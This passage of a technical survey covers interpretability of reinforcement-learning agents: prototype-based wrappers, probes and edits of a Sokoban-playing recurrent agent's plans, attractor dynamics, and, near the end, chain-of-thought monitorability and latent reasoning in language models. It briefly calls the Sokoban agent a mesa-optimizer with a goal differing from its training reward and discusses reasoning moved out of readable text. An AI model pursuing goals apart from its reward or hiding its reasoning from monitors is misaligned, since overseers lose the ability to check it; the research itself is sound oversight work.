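*ProtoX* (Ragodos, Lin and colleagues, 2022) instead uses prototypes in a surrogate model. The original agent still chooses the actions, and the surrogate learns to predict them from recorded states and actions. ProtoX needs no access to the agent's network or to the game, so it has to learn its own measure of similarity.

Comparing frames with prototypes is hard in a video game because two nearly identical frames may require different actions, for example just before and just after Mario has to jump. Two very different frames may also require the same action, such as jumping over a pipe or a hole in the ground. Ragodos and colleagues therefore distinguish *visual similarity* from *scenario similarity*, which means that the agent does the same thing for similar reasons.

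ProtoX learns visual similarity first. For each recorded state s, training picks a nearby moment s⁺ in which the agent took the same action and a nearby moment s⁻ in which it took a different one. Part of the loss is

max(‖f(s) − f(s⁺)‖² − ‖f(s) − f(s⁻)‖² + m, 0)

where f is the encoder and m is a margin. If the two squared distances are 1.0 and 1.5 and m = 1, the loss is 0.5. It reaches zero once s⁻ is farther from s than s⁺ is by at least the margin. A similar term separates s⁻ from a state at a distant time.

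The encoder then stays fixed, and a linear layer A brings together states that look different but call for the same action. A penalty of ‖AᵀA − I‖² limits how much A distorts distances. If AᵀA equaled I, A would preserve every distance and could not bring these states closer together, so the weight on the penalty determines how far ProtoX can depart from visual similarity. In one test, the 30 states closest to a jump over a hole were all jumps over holes before A was applied. Afterward, they included jumps over a green pipe.

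ProtoX also learns the prototypes. Every 25 rounds of training, it replaces each one with the encoding of the nearest recorded state, so that a person can see it as a game frame. Each action's score is a weighted sum of the current state's similarities to all the prototypes, including those for other actions. ProtoX predicts the action with the highest score.

Ragodos and colleagues compared ProtoX with an ordinary neural network trained on the same 30,000 recorded choices. The table shows how often each agreed with the original agent, first on ordinary test play and then only at moments when the agent changed its action.

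| Game | Prototypes | ProtoX, test play | Network, test play | ProtoX, changes | Network, changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 33 | 95% | 95% | 84% | 80% |
| Seaquest | 42 | 96% | 98% | 87% | 99% |
| Super Mario 1-1 | 17 | 93% | 99% | 94% | 97% |
| Super Mario 8-3 | 12 | 95% | 99% | 89% | 99% |

Using prototypes lowered agreement with the agent on ordinary play by 3 percentage points on average. The moments when the agent changes its action are a better test, because a rule that always repeated the previous action would get all of them wrong and everything else right. In Super Mario 8-3, ProtoX missed 11% of these changes and the network missed 1%. These figures measure fidelity rather than return, since Ragodos and colleagues wanted to explain the agent's play, not replace it.

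### Replacing the hand-picked examples

Hand-picking examples takes expert time, and different people may pick different ones. It becomes impractical in a task like Humanoid Standup, where the state is a long list of numbers and the agent controls 17 joints. But simple methods of learning the examples greatly reduce return. When Borzillo and colleagues made PW-Net's prototypes and output weights trainable and gave it a single projection layer, its return in Car Racing fell from 219 to 112.

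Their own design, *Shared-PW-Net*, recovers this loss. It has a pool of trainable prototypes and gives each action several slots. Each slot starts with a probability distribution over the pool, and a Gumbel softmax gradually concentrates the distribution on one prototype. Different actions can share a prototype, but a penalty discourages assigning the same one to two slots of the same action.

The choice of initial prototypes also matters. Borzillo and colleagues collect the states in which the original agent took each action strongly, cluster them, and use the cluster centres as the first prototypes. During training, the method regularly replaces the prototypes with encodings of real states. Shared-PW-Net scored 219.35 in Car Racing, against 218.41 for the original agent, and 13.03 in Pong, against 11.94.

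The wrapped Pong agent scored higher than the original although it matched the original's actions only 88% of the time. Some of these differences are harmless, because several of Pong's six actions move the paddle the same way. But the wrapped agent is still a new policy, and its prototypes explain its own choices but may not explain the original's.

Prototypes designed by people can still work better than learned ones. In *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Heterogeneous Energy Storage Systems* (2023), a policy that manages energy storage earned more with human-designed prototypes and had the highest reward in three of the four cases tested.

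### Principal Prototype Analysis

Vamshi and Yang suspected that learning the examples and the policy at the same time caused the losses, so they separated the two. Their method, *Principal Prototype Analysis*, first selects one recorded state for each type of action and then trains PW-Net with these examples fixed:

1. Run the original agent and record the encoding z and the action at every step.
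2. Give every encoding an action label. If the actions are continuous, use the component with the largest absolute value.
3. Train a small network on the encodings, together with one "proxy" vector for each label. One loss pulls encodings towards their own proxy and away from the others.
4. Add a second loss that preserves the local shape of the data, as described below.
5. For each label, find the recorded state closest to the trained proxy and use it as the prototype.

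(In the published formula for the loss in step 3, the signs are the wrong way round, so minimising it would push encodings away from their own proxy. This must be a misprint, since the text describes the opposite.)

The second loss rests on the idea that encodings lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the full space. The method approximates small pieces of this surface by flat ones, each with three dimensions. It treats two points as similar if one lies along the other's flat piece, and as different if it lies off it. With o for the distance off the piece and p for the distance along it, the similarity is

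s = 1 / (1 + o²)^α × 1 / (1 + p)^β

averaged over both directions. Take α = 4 and β = 0.5, values from Vamshi and Yang's experiments. A point one unit away along the piece has a similarity of 0.71, while a point one unit off it has a similarity of 0.06. The loss then pushes the pair towards a distance of 2(1 − s), which is 0.59 in the first case and 1.88 in the second. A plain average of the states with the same label would ignore this shape and could fall in a region the agent never visits.

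The table compares the result with two other ways of finding examples automatically.

| Task | Original agent | Principal Prototype Analysis | Learned with the policy | Cluster centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Racing | 219.56 | 220.91 | −10.23 | −1.56 |
| Bipedal Walker | 312.32 | 312.10 | 197.85 | −105.68 |
| Lunar Lander | 214.75 | 218.01 | 131.01 | −423.41 |
| Pong | 12.07 | 14.96 | 8.64 | −19.47 |
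| Acrobot | −85.54 | −83.12 | – | – |
| Humanoid Standup | 74,931 | 75,113 | – | – |

With automatically selected examples, agents lost essentially no return in any of the six tasks, and the Pong agent improved by almost three points. The size of the advantage over other methods is less certain. In Car Racing, PW-Net with learned prototypes scored −10 in this study and 112 in Borzillo and colleagues' experiments, so this baseline seems to depend heavily on the implementation. In Acrobot and Humanoid Standup, PW-Net did almost as well when its examples were simple averages, scoring −84.67 and 74,980, so careful selection made little difference.

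The labels also discard information. In Bipedal Walker, strong forward and backward pushes at the same joint get the same label, because step 2 ignores the sign, so they share one prototype. The wrapped agent still walks well, but a person who sees that prototype can't tell which way the leg is about to move.

### Whether people can predict failures

Vamshi and Yang tested their examples on two groups of 25 people, using Car Racing because non-experts understand driving. One group saw the prototypes. The other read that the car had learned from millions of simulations and that no explanation was available. Both groups then rated, on a five-point scale, whether the car would drive safely in each of 20 situations. The car drove safely in all ten situations from the normal game and failed in the other ten, which came from a modified game with new types of road and red obstacles.

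The two groups gave similar ratings for the normal situations. For the modified ones, the group with prototypes gave more accurate ratings, while the other group tended to overestimate safety. In a separate comparison, participants judged how well each prototype represented its action. The automatically selected example for accelerating did about as well as the hand-picked one, but participants slightly preferred the hand-picked examples for the other actions.

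The study doesn't show that people learned how the car decides. Every unfamiliar situation ended in failure and every familiar one was safe, so someone who distrusted anything unusual would have been right all 20 times. The prototypes show normal driving, which makes red obstacles look unusual by comparison. Randomly chosen pictures of normal driving might have helped just as much, even if the car didn't use them to decide. A better study would show such pictures to a control group and include unfamiliar roads that the car handles well and familiar ones where it fails.

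### What a match explains

The return figures support the claim that a prototype wrapper usually causes little loss in performance. How much it adds to understanding is harder to judge, because the encoder remains a black box. PW-Net shows which example the current state matched, but not why the two encodings are close.

A match could even contain almost no information about the scene. Suppose the original agent's braking output is a weighted sum of the encoding, y = w · z. A projection layer could learn to pass on little more than y, and PW-Net would then brake whenever y was close to its value in the example. The picture of a sharp bend would appear beside every decision to brake that hard, whether the cause was a bend, an obstacle or a shadow on the road. The wrapped agent would have a high return and high fidelity, but a person could learn from the match only that the car was braking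 about as hard as it did in the picture. Training PW-Net to imitate the original agent's actions doesn't by itself prevent this. Researchers could check for it by adding or removing the bend and the shadow separately and seeing which changes the similarity.

Ragodos and colleagues found a misleading match in a Mario agent they had trained, which never jumped and always ran into the first enemy. ProtoX matched the moment before the collision with a frame from the start of the game, when the way was clear. The prototype alone didn't show why ProtoX treated the two frames as similar, so they made a saliency map by covering patches of the prototype and measuring how much the similarity changed. Only the sky seemed to matter.

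Research on image classification has found the same weakness. Netzorg, Li and Yu (2023) report that ProtoPNet often learns to classify images from spurious or inconsistent parts. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) point out in *PIP-Net* that one prototype can stand for different real-world concepts, which makes it unintuitive to interpret. Carmichael, Redgrave and colleagues argue that interpreting prototypes indirectly severely limits what people can learn from them. PW-Net compares whole states, whereas ProtoPNet compares parts of an image, so a person interpreting PW-Net also has to guess which part of the picture mattered.

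Kenny and colleagues argue that PW-Net's explanations are not made up afterwards, because the network has to choose its actions by comparison with its prototypes. Kenny (2024) makes a similar argument for a later system, the *Concept-Wrapper Network* (CW-Net), which explains the decisions of a real self-driving car through named concepts. He calls its explanations causally faithful and reports that they do not reduce driving performance. MIT News gives "close to cyclist" as an example of a concept, and reports that the explanations helped safety drivers on a private track predict the car's behaviour more accurately. A larger simulation study with non-experts had similar results.

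This answers the objection that the examples play no part in the decision, but not the objection about the encoder. Even if similarity to a sharp bend causes the car to brake, predicting whether it will brake at the next bend requires knowing what raises that similarity. Named concepts are easier to check. If the score for "close to cyclist" is high on an empty road, anyone can see that it is wrong, whereas no fact about the road determines how similar it is to a picture. But someone has to define the concepts first, and the network that computes their scores is still hard to interpret.

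### When the encoder has a memory

None of the studies of PW-Net, ProtoX, Shared-PW-Net or Principal Prototype Analysis reports using a recurrent encoder. The Car Racing and Pong agents are convolutional networks, and the Humanoid Standup agent is an ordinary feed-forward network. The Pong agent receives several stacked frames, and ProtoX takes a fixed number of recent frames as input. Borzillo and colleagues, and Vamshi and Yang, criticise extracting finite-state machines for being limited to particular kinds of network, but there is no evidence yet that their own methods work for agents with memory.

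PW-Net's formulas allow it to wrap a recurrent agent, because the hidden state is a vector and can take the place of z. The meaning of an example changes, however, because this vector depends on everything the agent has seen since the episode began.

In a T-maze, the prototype for "turn left" would be the hidden state at the junction after a left cue, and the prototype for "turn right" would be the hidden state there after a right cue. A well-trained agent would match the correct prototype and turn correctly. But a person who asked why it turned that way would see the same picture of the junction for either prototype, so the explanation would be causally faithful but useless. A short clip would help only if it reached back to the cue, and a clip of the whole episode would include the cue without showing that it was the important frame.

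Prototypes can be hard to interpret even in agents without recurrence. In Seaquest, the agent that ProtoX imitates fires at enemies before they appear on the screen, so some of the learned prototypes show it firing with no enemy in sight. Ragodos and colleagues list this as a limitation because only someone who knows the game can guess why the agent fires.

Elapsed time also affects the match. An entry that stores the cue as 1 and fades by 1% per step, as in the earlier T-maze example, holds 0.90 after 10 steps and 0.37 after 100. If the prototype comes from a 10-cell corridor and PW-Net compares this entry directly, the similarity at the end of a 100-cell corridor is 1.5, compared with 9.2 for a perfect match. The agent remembers the same fact in both cases. Several prototypes for different delays might solve this problem, but a person would then have more examples to look at.

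At least in supervised learning, an example can represent a whole sequence. Ming, Xu and colleagues (2019) built ProSeNet, which classifies sequences such as heart recordings and sentences by comparing them with stored examples, called prototypes. It was about as accurate as the best deep networks, and in a user study its prototypes agreed well with human knowledge. However, a sentence takes seconds to read and needs only one label, while an agent makes a decision at every step and may have a history of 500 frames by step 500.

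A fair test would need a task in which the same frame requires different actions depending on the past, such as a T-maze or the MIKASA-Robo task with a ball under a cup. Researchers would first train a recurrent agent that solves the task, then add the prototype wrapper and measure how much return the agent loses.

The researchers would also have to test what people learn. Participants could see pairs of situations with identical current frames but different pasts, and predict the agent's next action in each. Those who see only the last frame of the situation and of the matching example can do no better than chance, which is 50% when there are two actions. Other groups could see a short clip or the full history, and their improvement over chance would measure how well the examples explain the memory. A control group should see the full history of the situation with random clips of the agent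 in place of the matching examples, since people may work out the task without the prototypes. The researchers could also swap in the hidden state from another episode, as in the test suggested earlier for attention maps. If the prototypes reflect the memory, both the match and the action should change.

Even if the test succeeded, part of the memory would remain unexplained. PW-Net's prototypes sit between the hidden state and the action, but the agent would still pass its full hidden state to the next time step. In the T-maze corridor, the agent walks forward whichever cue it saw, so a single "walk forward" prototype could choose the action without showing what the agent remembered. A designer could avoid this by putting the prototypes in the memory loop and letting the agent carry forward only the best match. The memory would then have a finite number of states, like a state machine extracted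 from a network, and each state would come with an example history that a person could watch. But the agent would lose every distinction that its stored examples did not capture, and no one has measured how much this would reduce its return.

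## Reading the hidden state of an unmodified recurrent agent

A researcher can also leave a trained recurrent agent unmodified and try to work out what its hidden state contains. This doesn't reduce the agent's return, but it can take a lot of research effort, as work on an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban shows.

### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. It cannot pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent receives a reward of 10 for finishing and 1 for each box it puts on a target, and loses 0.1 for every step.

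The agent sees the whole board, so it doesn't need memory to recover missing information the way it would in a T-maze. A hidden state can still help by letting the agent carry unfinished calculations from one step to the next.

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the *Deep Repeated ConvLSTM* (DRC) agent. A ConvLSTM is an LSTM whose hidden state is a stack of grids, called *channels*, instead of a list of numbers. Each square of the board has an entry in every channel. The network updates these entries by *convolution*, which computes the new value at each square as a weighted sum of the values at that square and its neighbours, with the same weights everywhere on the board.

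The version called DRC(3,3) has three ConvLSTM layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Each run is a *tick*. If i is the encoded image of the board and s is the hidden state of all the layers, then

s_new = f(f(f(s_old, i), i), i)

The agent therefore performs nine layers of computation before every move. Its hidden state has 19,200 numbers, with 32 channels per layer on a 10 × 10 board and two numbers for each entry (the LSTM's cell and its output).

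Guez and colleagues gave the agent no model of the game and no search procedure, but it behaved in several ways like a program that plans ahead. It learned from relatively little data and solved new levels well:

| Network | Levels solved after 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet (a large memoryless network) | 14% | 96% |
| I2A (a network designed for planning) | 21% | 84% |
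| LSTM with an ordinary, flat hidden state | 5% | 74% |

The agent also solved more levels when it had to stand still for a few steps before its first move, possibly because it used those steps for extra computation. But behaviour alone can't show whether the agent plans, since many learned rules of thumb might together produce the same results.

### Linear probes

A *probe* is a small model that predicts a named fact from a network's internal activations. A linear probe computes one score for each possible answer k:

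l_k = w_k · g

where g is the vector of activations and w_k is a vector of learned weights. The answer with the highest score is the prediction. The researcher trains only the probe and leaves the network as it is.

A linear probe can separate the facts in the earlier example, where each of two entries combined a fact about a key with a fact about a door. With weights of 1 and 1, the probe adds the entries and recovers whether the agent holds the key. But the researcher has to think of the key first, because a probe detects only what it was trained to detect.

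Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes on a DRC(3,3) agent to predict two facts about every square:

- *Agent approach direction*: the direction from which the agent will next step onto this square.
- *Box push direction*: the direction in which the agent will next push a box off this square.

Each question has five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never. The correct answers depend on what the agent does later, so Bush and colleagues could label a board only after the episode had ended.

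Plain accuracy is misleading because the answer for most squares is "never". If 90% of the squares are "never", a probe that always gives this answer is 90% accurate. Bush and colleagues therefore used the *macro F1 score*, which is the average of the F1 scores for all five answers. The F1 score for an answer combines how often the probe is right when it gives that answer with the share of true cases it finds. The probe that always predicts "never" would have a macro F1 score of only 0.19.

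Probes on the hidden state did far better than probes on the raw image of the board, so the network had already computed much of what was needed to predict its own moves. A probe that read only the 32 numbers at one square did almost as well as one that also read the eight surrounding squares, so the network stores the information about a square at that square.

### Watching a plan form

The probe's predictions for a whole board form a map of arrows, which Bush and colleagues interpret as the agent's plan. The arrows usually trace connected paths from boxes to targets, often within the first few steps of an episode.

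The arrows change from tick to tick in ways that resemble a search. Some paths grow forwards from a box, some grow backwards from a target, and several can grow at once. In one level, the first arrows led a box down a short corridor to the nearest target, which would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box. Over the next few ticks, the arrows shifted to a longer route that left the corridor open. In other levels, two boxes initially had paths to the same target, and one path then moved to a free target.

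These examples come from levels built to make the plans easy to see, so they show what can happen but not how often. Results averaged over 1,000 episodes support them. When Bush and colleagues kept the agent still for five steps, giving it 15 extra ticks, the probe's predictions of its later behaviour improved over those ticks.

### Changing the plan

A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe reads. Suppose one channel determines the next push, while a second channel rises and falls with the first but affects nothing. A probe could read the second channel and predict every push correctly. To rule this out, the researcher has to change the activations and check whether the behaviour changes as predicted.

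Bush and colleagues did this by adding a probe's weight vector for an answer to the activations at a square:

g′ = g + w_k

They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. When they did this in the third layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of the levels that tested its own path and pushed the box the long way in 80.6% of the levels that tested a box's path. With random vectors of similar size, the figures were 27.8% and 4.1%. The effect on boxes was weaker in the first layer, at 56.2% against 31.5% with random vectors.

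Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test. They used difficult levels from a standard collection and tried to change a single move at a time. Instead of adding a fixed vector, they made the smallest change that raised the score for the desired answer to a chosen value α:

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h · p) / ‖p‖²

Here p is the probe's weight vector. For example, if p = (3, 4), the current score is 5 and α = 30, the formula adds (3, 4) once, which raises the score by 25, to 30. The researchers also set the scores for the other directions to zero.

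| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Intended change in behaviour, average | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

In the best case, the method succeeds if it can produce any of the alternative directions without an obvious dead end. The box probe predicts well, and edits based on it often work. The probe for the next box predicts fairly well, but edits based on it almost never change which box the agent moves.

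Edits to the agent's own direction succeeded 98.8% of the time in one study and 7.1% in the other. Differences between the tests could explain much of this gap. Bush and colleagues changed several squares at once in levels with two workable routes, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues changed one square in the middle of a difficult puzzle. A failed edit is also weak evidence that the network ignores the information, because the rest of the hidden state still contains the old plan after one square is changed. Once the edit stops, the agent usually returns to a better plan.

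### Why the agent paces

The probes also explained why, early in a level, the agent sometimes walks in a circle back to where it started without touching a box, even though each step reduces its reward by 0.1.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that these detours give the network more ticks before an irreversible push. They compared steps in a cycle with other steps at the same point in an episode. The box probe's F1 score was 51% at the start of a cycle and 68% on the other steps, so the agent tended to start cycles when its plan was poor. The score rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles, compared with 0.60 on the other steps.

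Two interventions support this explanation. Forcing the agent to stand still for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced each cycle with an equal number of steps standing still, the agent then followed the same path for at least 30 steps in 60% or more of the levels.

They also retrained the agent with a "do nothing" action that carried a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty, the more the agent stood still instead of walking in circles, but the total time it spent doing either stayed about the same. The share of levels solved fell from 70% to 60% across these versions.

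Six extra steps reduce the agent's reward by 0.6, and finishing a level adds 10. Ignoring discounting and the rewards for single boxes, pacing for six steps therefore increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of finishing by more than 6 percentage points. In the original agent, six steps of standing still raised the success rate by 4.7% on average, and helped more on levels with long solutions. On the levels it failed without the extra time, the agent tended to push the first box too early.

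The plan extends far ahead, and the box probe could predict more than 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. But Taufeeque and colleagues could not find several complete plans represented at once, or a value attached to each, and tentatively concluded that the network does not search by comparing finished plans. Bush and colleagues had described the same kind of behaviour as an evaluative search.

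### Path channels

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then examined the weights that produce the plan. They manually inspected all 96 channels of the network from the 2024 study and found that they could read many of them without a probe. In a "box right" channel, for instance, a high value at a square means a box on that square will be pushed to the right.

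| What the channels represent | Number |
|---|---|
| Future moves of boxes | 20 |
| Future moves of the agent | 10 |
| Several directions of movement combined | 29 |
| The agent's next action | 8 |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No label found | 21 |

The first three groups make up the 59 *path channels*. Some hold moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and others, the long-term channels, hold later ones. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second crossing until the first is over.

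Taufeeque and colleagues tested the labels by erasing what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step, while letting the network recompute those channels' values from the current image. Erasing all the path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing 37 random path channels lowered it by 41.3%, while erasing the 37 non-path channels lowered it by 10.5%. The path channels therefore hold most of the long-term plan, though the others contribute something.

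Editing the path channels also changed the agent's behaviour more reliably than editing through probes. Success in the best case rose from 20.7% to 53.2% for the agent's movements and from 82.5% to 86.3% for boxes, though the increase for boxes is within the uncertainty of the two figures. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the difference to the problem described above, that the probes had also put weight on channels that merely correlated with the plan. Editing the next-action channels worked more than 98% of the time, but this result is less informative because those channels lie just before the output.

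### How a path grows

The *kernels*, which are the small grids of weights used in the convolutions, show how the network builds a path. Take a row of six squares with a box on square 1 and a target on square 6. The box has to be pushed right from squares 1 to 5. In simplified form, the "box right" channel changes like this:

| | 1 (box) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
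| Start | → | | | | → | |
| After one update | → | → | | → | → | |
| After two updates | → | → | → | → | → | |

The encoder, which processes the image, starts the path beside the box and beside the target. A forward kernel then activates a square if its left neighbour is active, because a box pushed right from square 1 lands on square 2. A backward kernel activates a square if its right neighbour is active. Other kernels add turns by passing activation from one channel to another, for example from "down" to "right". Their weights are smaller, so the network tends to extend the path in a straight line until something blocks the way.

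Walls and targets add negative values that stop a path from growing through them. The same kernels carry these negative values back along the path, which is a form of backtracking. If a forward path runs into an obstacle, the backward kernel weakens the path's last square, then the one before it, which leaves room for another route.

When two routes compete, the short-term channels for different directions suppress one another at the same square. In a test level where a box could go down and then right, or right and then down, the two routes began with nearly equal activations. The slightly stronger route suppressed the other within two steps. After the researchers set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

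This partly settles the disagreement about search. The network develops alternatives at the same time and chooses between them, but it compares activations at a square instead of calculating a value for each complete plan. It doesn't appear to store route length in the path channels either. It usually chooses shorter routes because they connect a box with a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

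Taufeeque and colleagues also describe the agent as a *mesa-optimizer*, meaning a trained system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning. They argue that the path activations act as a learned value function that differs from the training reward by leaving out the penalty for each step. Whether the label fits depends on what counts as pursuing a goal.

Their account can also predict what happens outside training. The agent trained only on 10 × 10 boards, where long paths are rare. Multiplying the path-extension weights by 1.4 helped longer paths persist, and the agent then solved a 40 × 40 level.

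The explanation is still partial. Twenty-one channels, or 22% of the total, have no label, and many kernels follow the described pattern only roughly. The detailed analysis covers one network, although an automatic labelling method found similar channels and kernels in four other networks trained from different random weights. Even this partial explanation took several studies, and the network has 1.29 million parameters, which is small by current standards.

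### Fixed points and attractors

Another approach is to treat the hidden state as a point moving through space and study where it tends to go. This doesn't require naming the individual entries.

A *fixed point* is a hidden state that the network maps to itself while the input stays constant. It is an *attractor* if nearby states move towards it. To test this, researchers approximate the update near the fixed point by a matrix and calculate its eigenvalues, which give the factors by which small deviations grow or shrink at each step. If every eigenvalue has a magnitude below 1, small deviations die out and the fixed point is an attractor.

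A memory with one entry and the update h′ = tanh(2h) has three fixed points, at 0 and at about ±0.96. A small deviation from 0 doubles at each step, so that point is unstable. The other two are stable, because a small deviation from either shrinks to about a sixth of its size at each step. Starting at 0.1, the memory moves to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64 and 0.85, and settles near 0.96. The memory can therefore hold one bit indefinitely, and an agent in a T-maze could use one stable fixed point for "left" and the other for "right".

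Much of this work comes from neuroscience and supervised tasks. An agent adds a complication because its actions change what it sees next. Ger and Barak (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, used policy gradients to train a 100-unit network to bring a moving mass to rest at a target. The network received the mass's position but not its velocity.

The agent first learned to push the mass toward the target with a force proportional to its distance from the target. At this stage the recurrent weights had hardly changed from their small starting values, so the network alone looked stable and had almost no memory. But the network and the mass together were unstable. In a simplified linear version, the eigenvalues of the joint system are 1 ± √σ, where σ measures how strongly the output responds to the input. For σ = −0.04 their magnitude is about 1.02, so the oscillations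 grow by a factor of 2.7 over a 50-step episode.

Progress then stalled until the joint system became stable, when the network learned to infer the velocity from past positions. Examining only the recurrent weights would not have shown why the early policy failed.

In another case of high fidelity with low return, Ger and Barak trained a network to imitate an already trained network of the same architecture on random inputs. For a while, its imitation improved slightly while its control of the mass became much worse.

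### Cycles in hidden-state space

In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for attractors in agents whose tasks require memory. Some agents navigated 10 × 10 mazes while seeing only the 3 × 3 block of squares around them, and others played games with randomly generated levels, such as CoinRun, Heist and Jumper. The networks included simple recurrent networks, GRUs and Mamba. Each agent played the same maze or level repeatedly and kept its hidden state between episodes, so it could remember what it had learned about the task.

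Once an agent had found a good route, its hidden state settled into a closed loop that it repeated in every episode. After a disturbance, it returned to the loop. A loop that attracts nearby states in this way is called a *limit cycle*. Li and colleagues measured this attraction by running two copies of an agent from slightly different states and averaging log(δₜ₊₁/δₜ), where δ is the distance between the copies. If the distance shrinks by 1% per step, the average is about −0.01. The average was mostly negative for trained agents and positive for random networks.

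Loops are not very surprising in this setting, because an agent that repeats the same route sees the same sequence of observations. If the network forgets small disturbances, its hidden state will come to repeat with them. Li and colleagues give a similar explanation, and add that the loop must also produce the actions that lead to those observations. They found loops that did this only in trained networks.

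Similar routes have similar loops. When Li and colleagues matched the layout of the routes to that of the loops' centres, the correlations stayed above 0.7 in all ten dimensions they compared. In a random network made to produce the same actions, the correlations dropped sharply after three dimensions.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the agent uses these dimensions. They gave an agent the hidden state for the best route but randomised all except the best-matched dimensions. The agent settled on the route after about 50 steps instead of about 250. When they randomised only the best-matched dimensions, the advantage disappeared. This is good evidence that the agent's knowledge of the route is stored in these dimensions. It doesn't explain how the agent works out the route, which they leave to future work. Their results also cover only tasks with repeated episodes, and their measure of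 similarity between routes was designed mainly for two-dimensional navigation.

### Discrete behaviour without separate attractors

A network can have a few distinct modes of behaviour without having one attractor for each. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (Torre, Viscione and colleagues, 2025) describes an example, though not from reinforcement learning, since the networks had no reward and no environment to act in. They learned to imitate the output of a *hidden Markov model*, a process that jumps at random between a few hidden states, each with its own probabilities for what it emits. The hidden Markov models had two to five states, arranged in a chain, in a ring or with every state connected to every other. The networks received only random noise as input.

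Without noise, each trained network settled at a single fixed point, however many states it imitated. With noise, its hidden state circled through slow regions that corresponded to different outputs, jumping quickly between them. In the network that imitated two states, two large groups of units gradually accumulated noise, and two sets of three "kick neurons" triggered the jumps. When Torre and colleagues silenced the kick neurons, the network stayed in its current region.

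A method that extracts a finite-state machine by grouping nearby hidden states would probably find the slow regions and could represent them as the machine's states. It would miss the noise that accumulates within each region and determines when the next jump happens. No one has shown that recurrent policies trained on reward use this mechanism, so this is only a possible problem for agents.

### How much depends on the grid

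The Sokoban results are far more specific than the others. They show which box the agent will push, where and in which direction, and how the weights compute this. Much of this depends on a hidden state whose spatial layout matches the board.

The alignment makes probes very small. Bush and colleagues' single-square probe has 32 weights for each of five answers, or 160 weights, and the same weights work for every square. Each layer's cell state has 2,048 numbers on their 8 × 8 board. If those numbers formed one unordered list, researchers would need a separate probe for each square, and each probe would have to read the whole list. This would take 64 × 5 × 2,048, or about 655,000, weights. A probe that large could learn to compute the plan itself, so its success would be weaker evidence that the network had computed it. The path channels would also be much harder to spot, because researchers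 could no longer view each channel as a picture of the board.

There is some evidence that the methods work beyond DRC(3,3). Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in DRC agents with other numbers of layers and ticks, in a memoryless ResNet and, in preliminary tests, in an agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man. But all of these networks process a board with convolutions. Bush and colleagues acknowledge that whether a generic agent learns to plan in a generic environment is still an open question.

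The flat LSTM in Guez and colleagues' comparison would be a natural network to test next. It solved 74% of the levels, compared with 99% for the DRC agent, so on this task the network that is easier to read also performs better. The designers arranged the DRC agent's memory as a grid to improve performance, and its readability was a by-product. Memory has no equally obvious shape when the task has no map, such as when an agent must remember a spoken instruction.

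Researchers can still use probes and interventions on such an agent if they can name the facts it needs to remember. In a T-maze, a researcher could train a probe to recover the cue from a GRU's hidden state, change the stored cue halfway down the corridor, and check whether the agent turns the other way. The encoding may change along the corridor, so a probe trained near the entrance might fail near the junction, and the researcher would have to train probes at several distances. Findings from Sokoban are of little help here because the agent always sees the whole board, and its hidden state mainly holds future moves rather than facts that have disappeared from view.

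## Recurrent reasoning in language models and the loss of readable text

The Sokoban agent in the previous section runs the same layers three times before each move. Some language models now similarly repeat layers before each word, with the same trade-off between performance and readable memory.

A language model writes text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. When developers train it by reinforcement learning to solve problems, the model is the policy, each token is an action, and a correct final answer earns a reward. Such models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. These steps serve as a memory that people can read. To work out (9 + 8) × 2, for example, a model may write "9 + 8 = 17" and then read the 17 back from its own text.

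An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of sequential calculations before producing each token. A longer chain of calculation must pass through the text. This text isn't always a faithful account of how the model reached its answer, but it is still useful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* covers reasoning models of the kind that developers train by reinforcement learning. It reports that reading the chain of thought reveals far more than watching only actions and final outputs, and that longer chains reveal more.

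*Latent reasoning* moves some reasoning steps from text into vectors that the network feeds back into itself. Most of the models below learned from text or worked solutions, without reinforcement learning, so findings about them may not hold for models trained on reward.

### Reusing layers before each token

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a model called Huginn with 3.5 billion parameters. It chooses each token as follows:

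1. Two layers turn the text so far into vectors e.
2. The model fills a state s₀ with random numbers.
3. A block of four layers computes sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), and repeats this r times with the same weights.
4. Two final layers, the *coda*, turn the last state into probabilities for the next token.

With r = 32, the text passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although Huginn has only eight distinct ones. Huginn normally restarts its looped state from random numbers at each token, whereas a recurrent policy carries its hidden state from one step to the next. Later tokens can therefore use earlier calculations only through attention and the written text.

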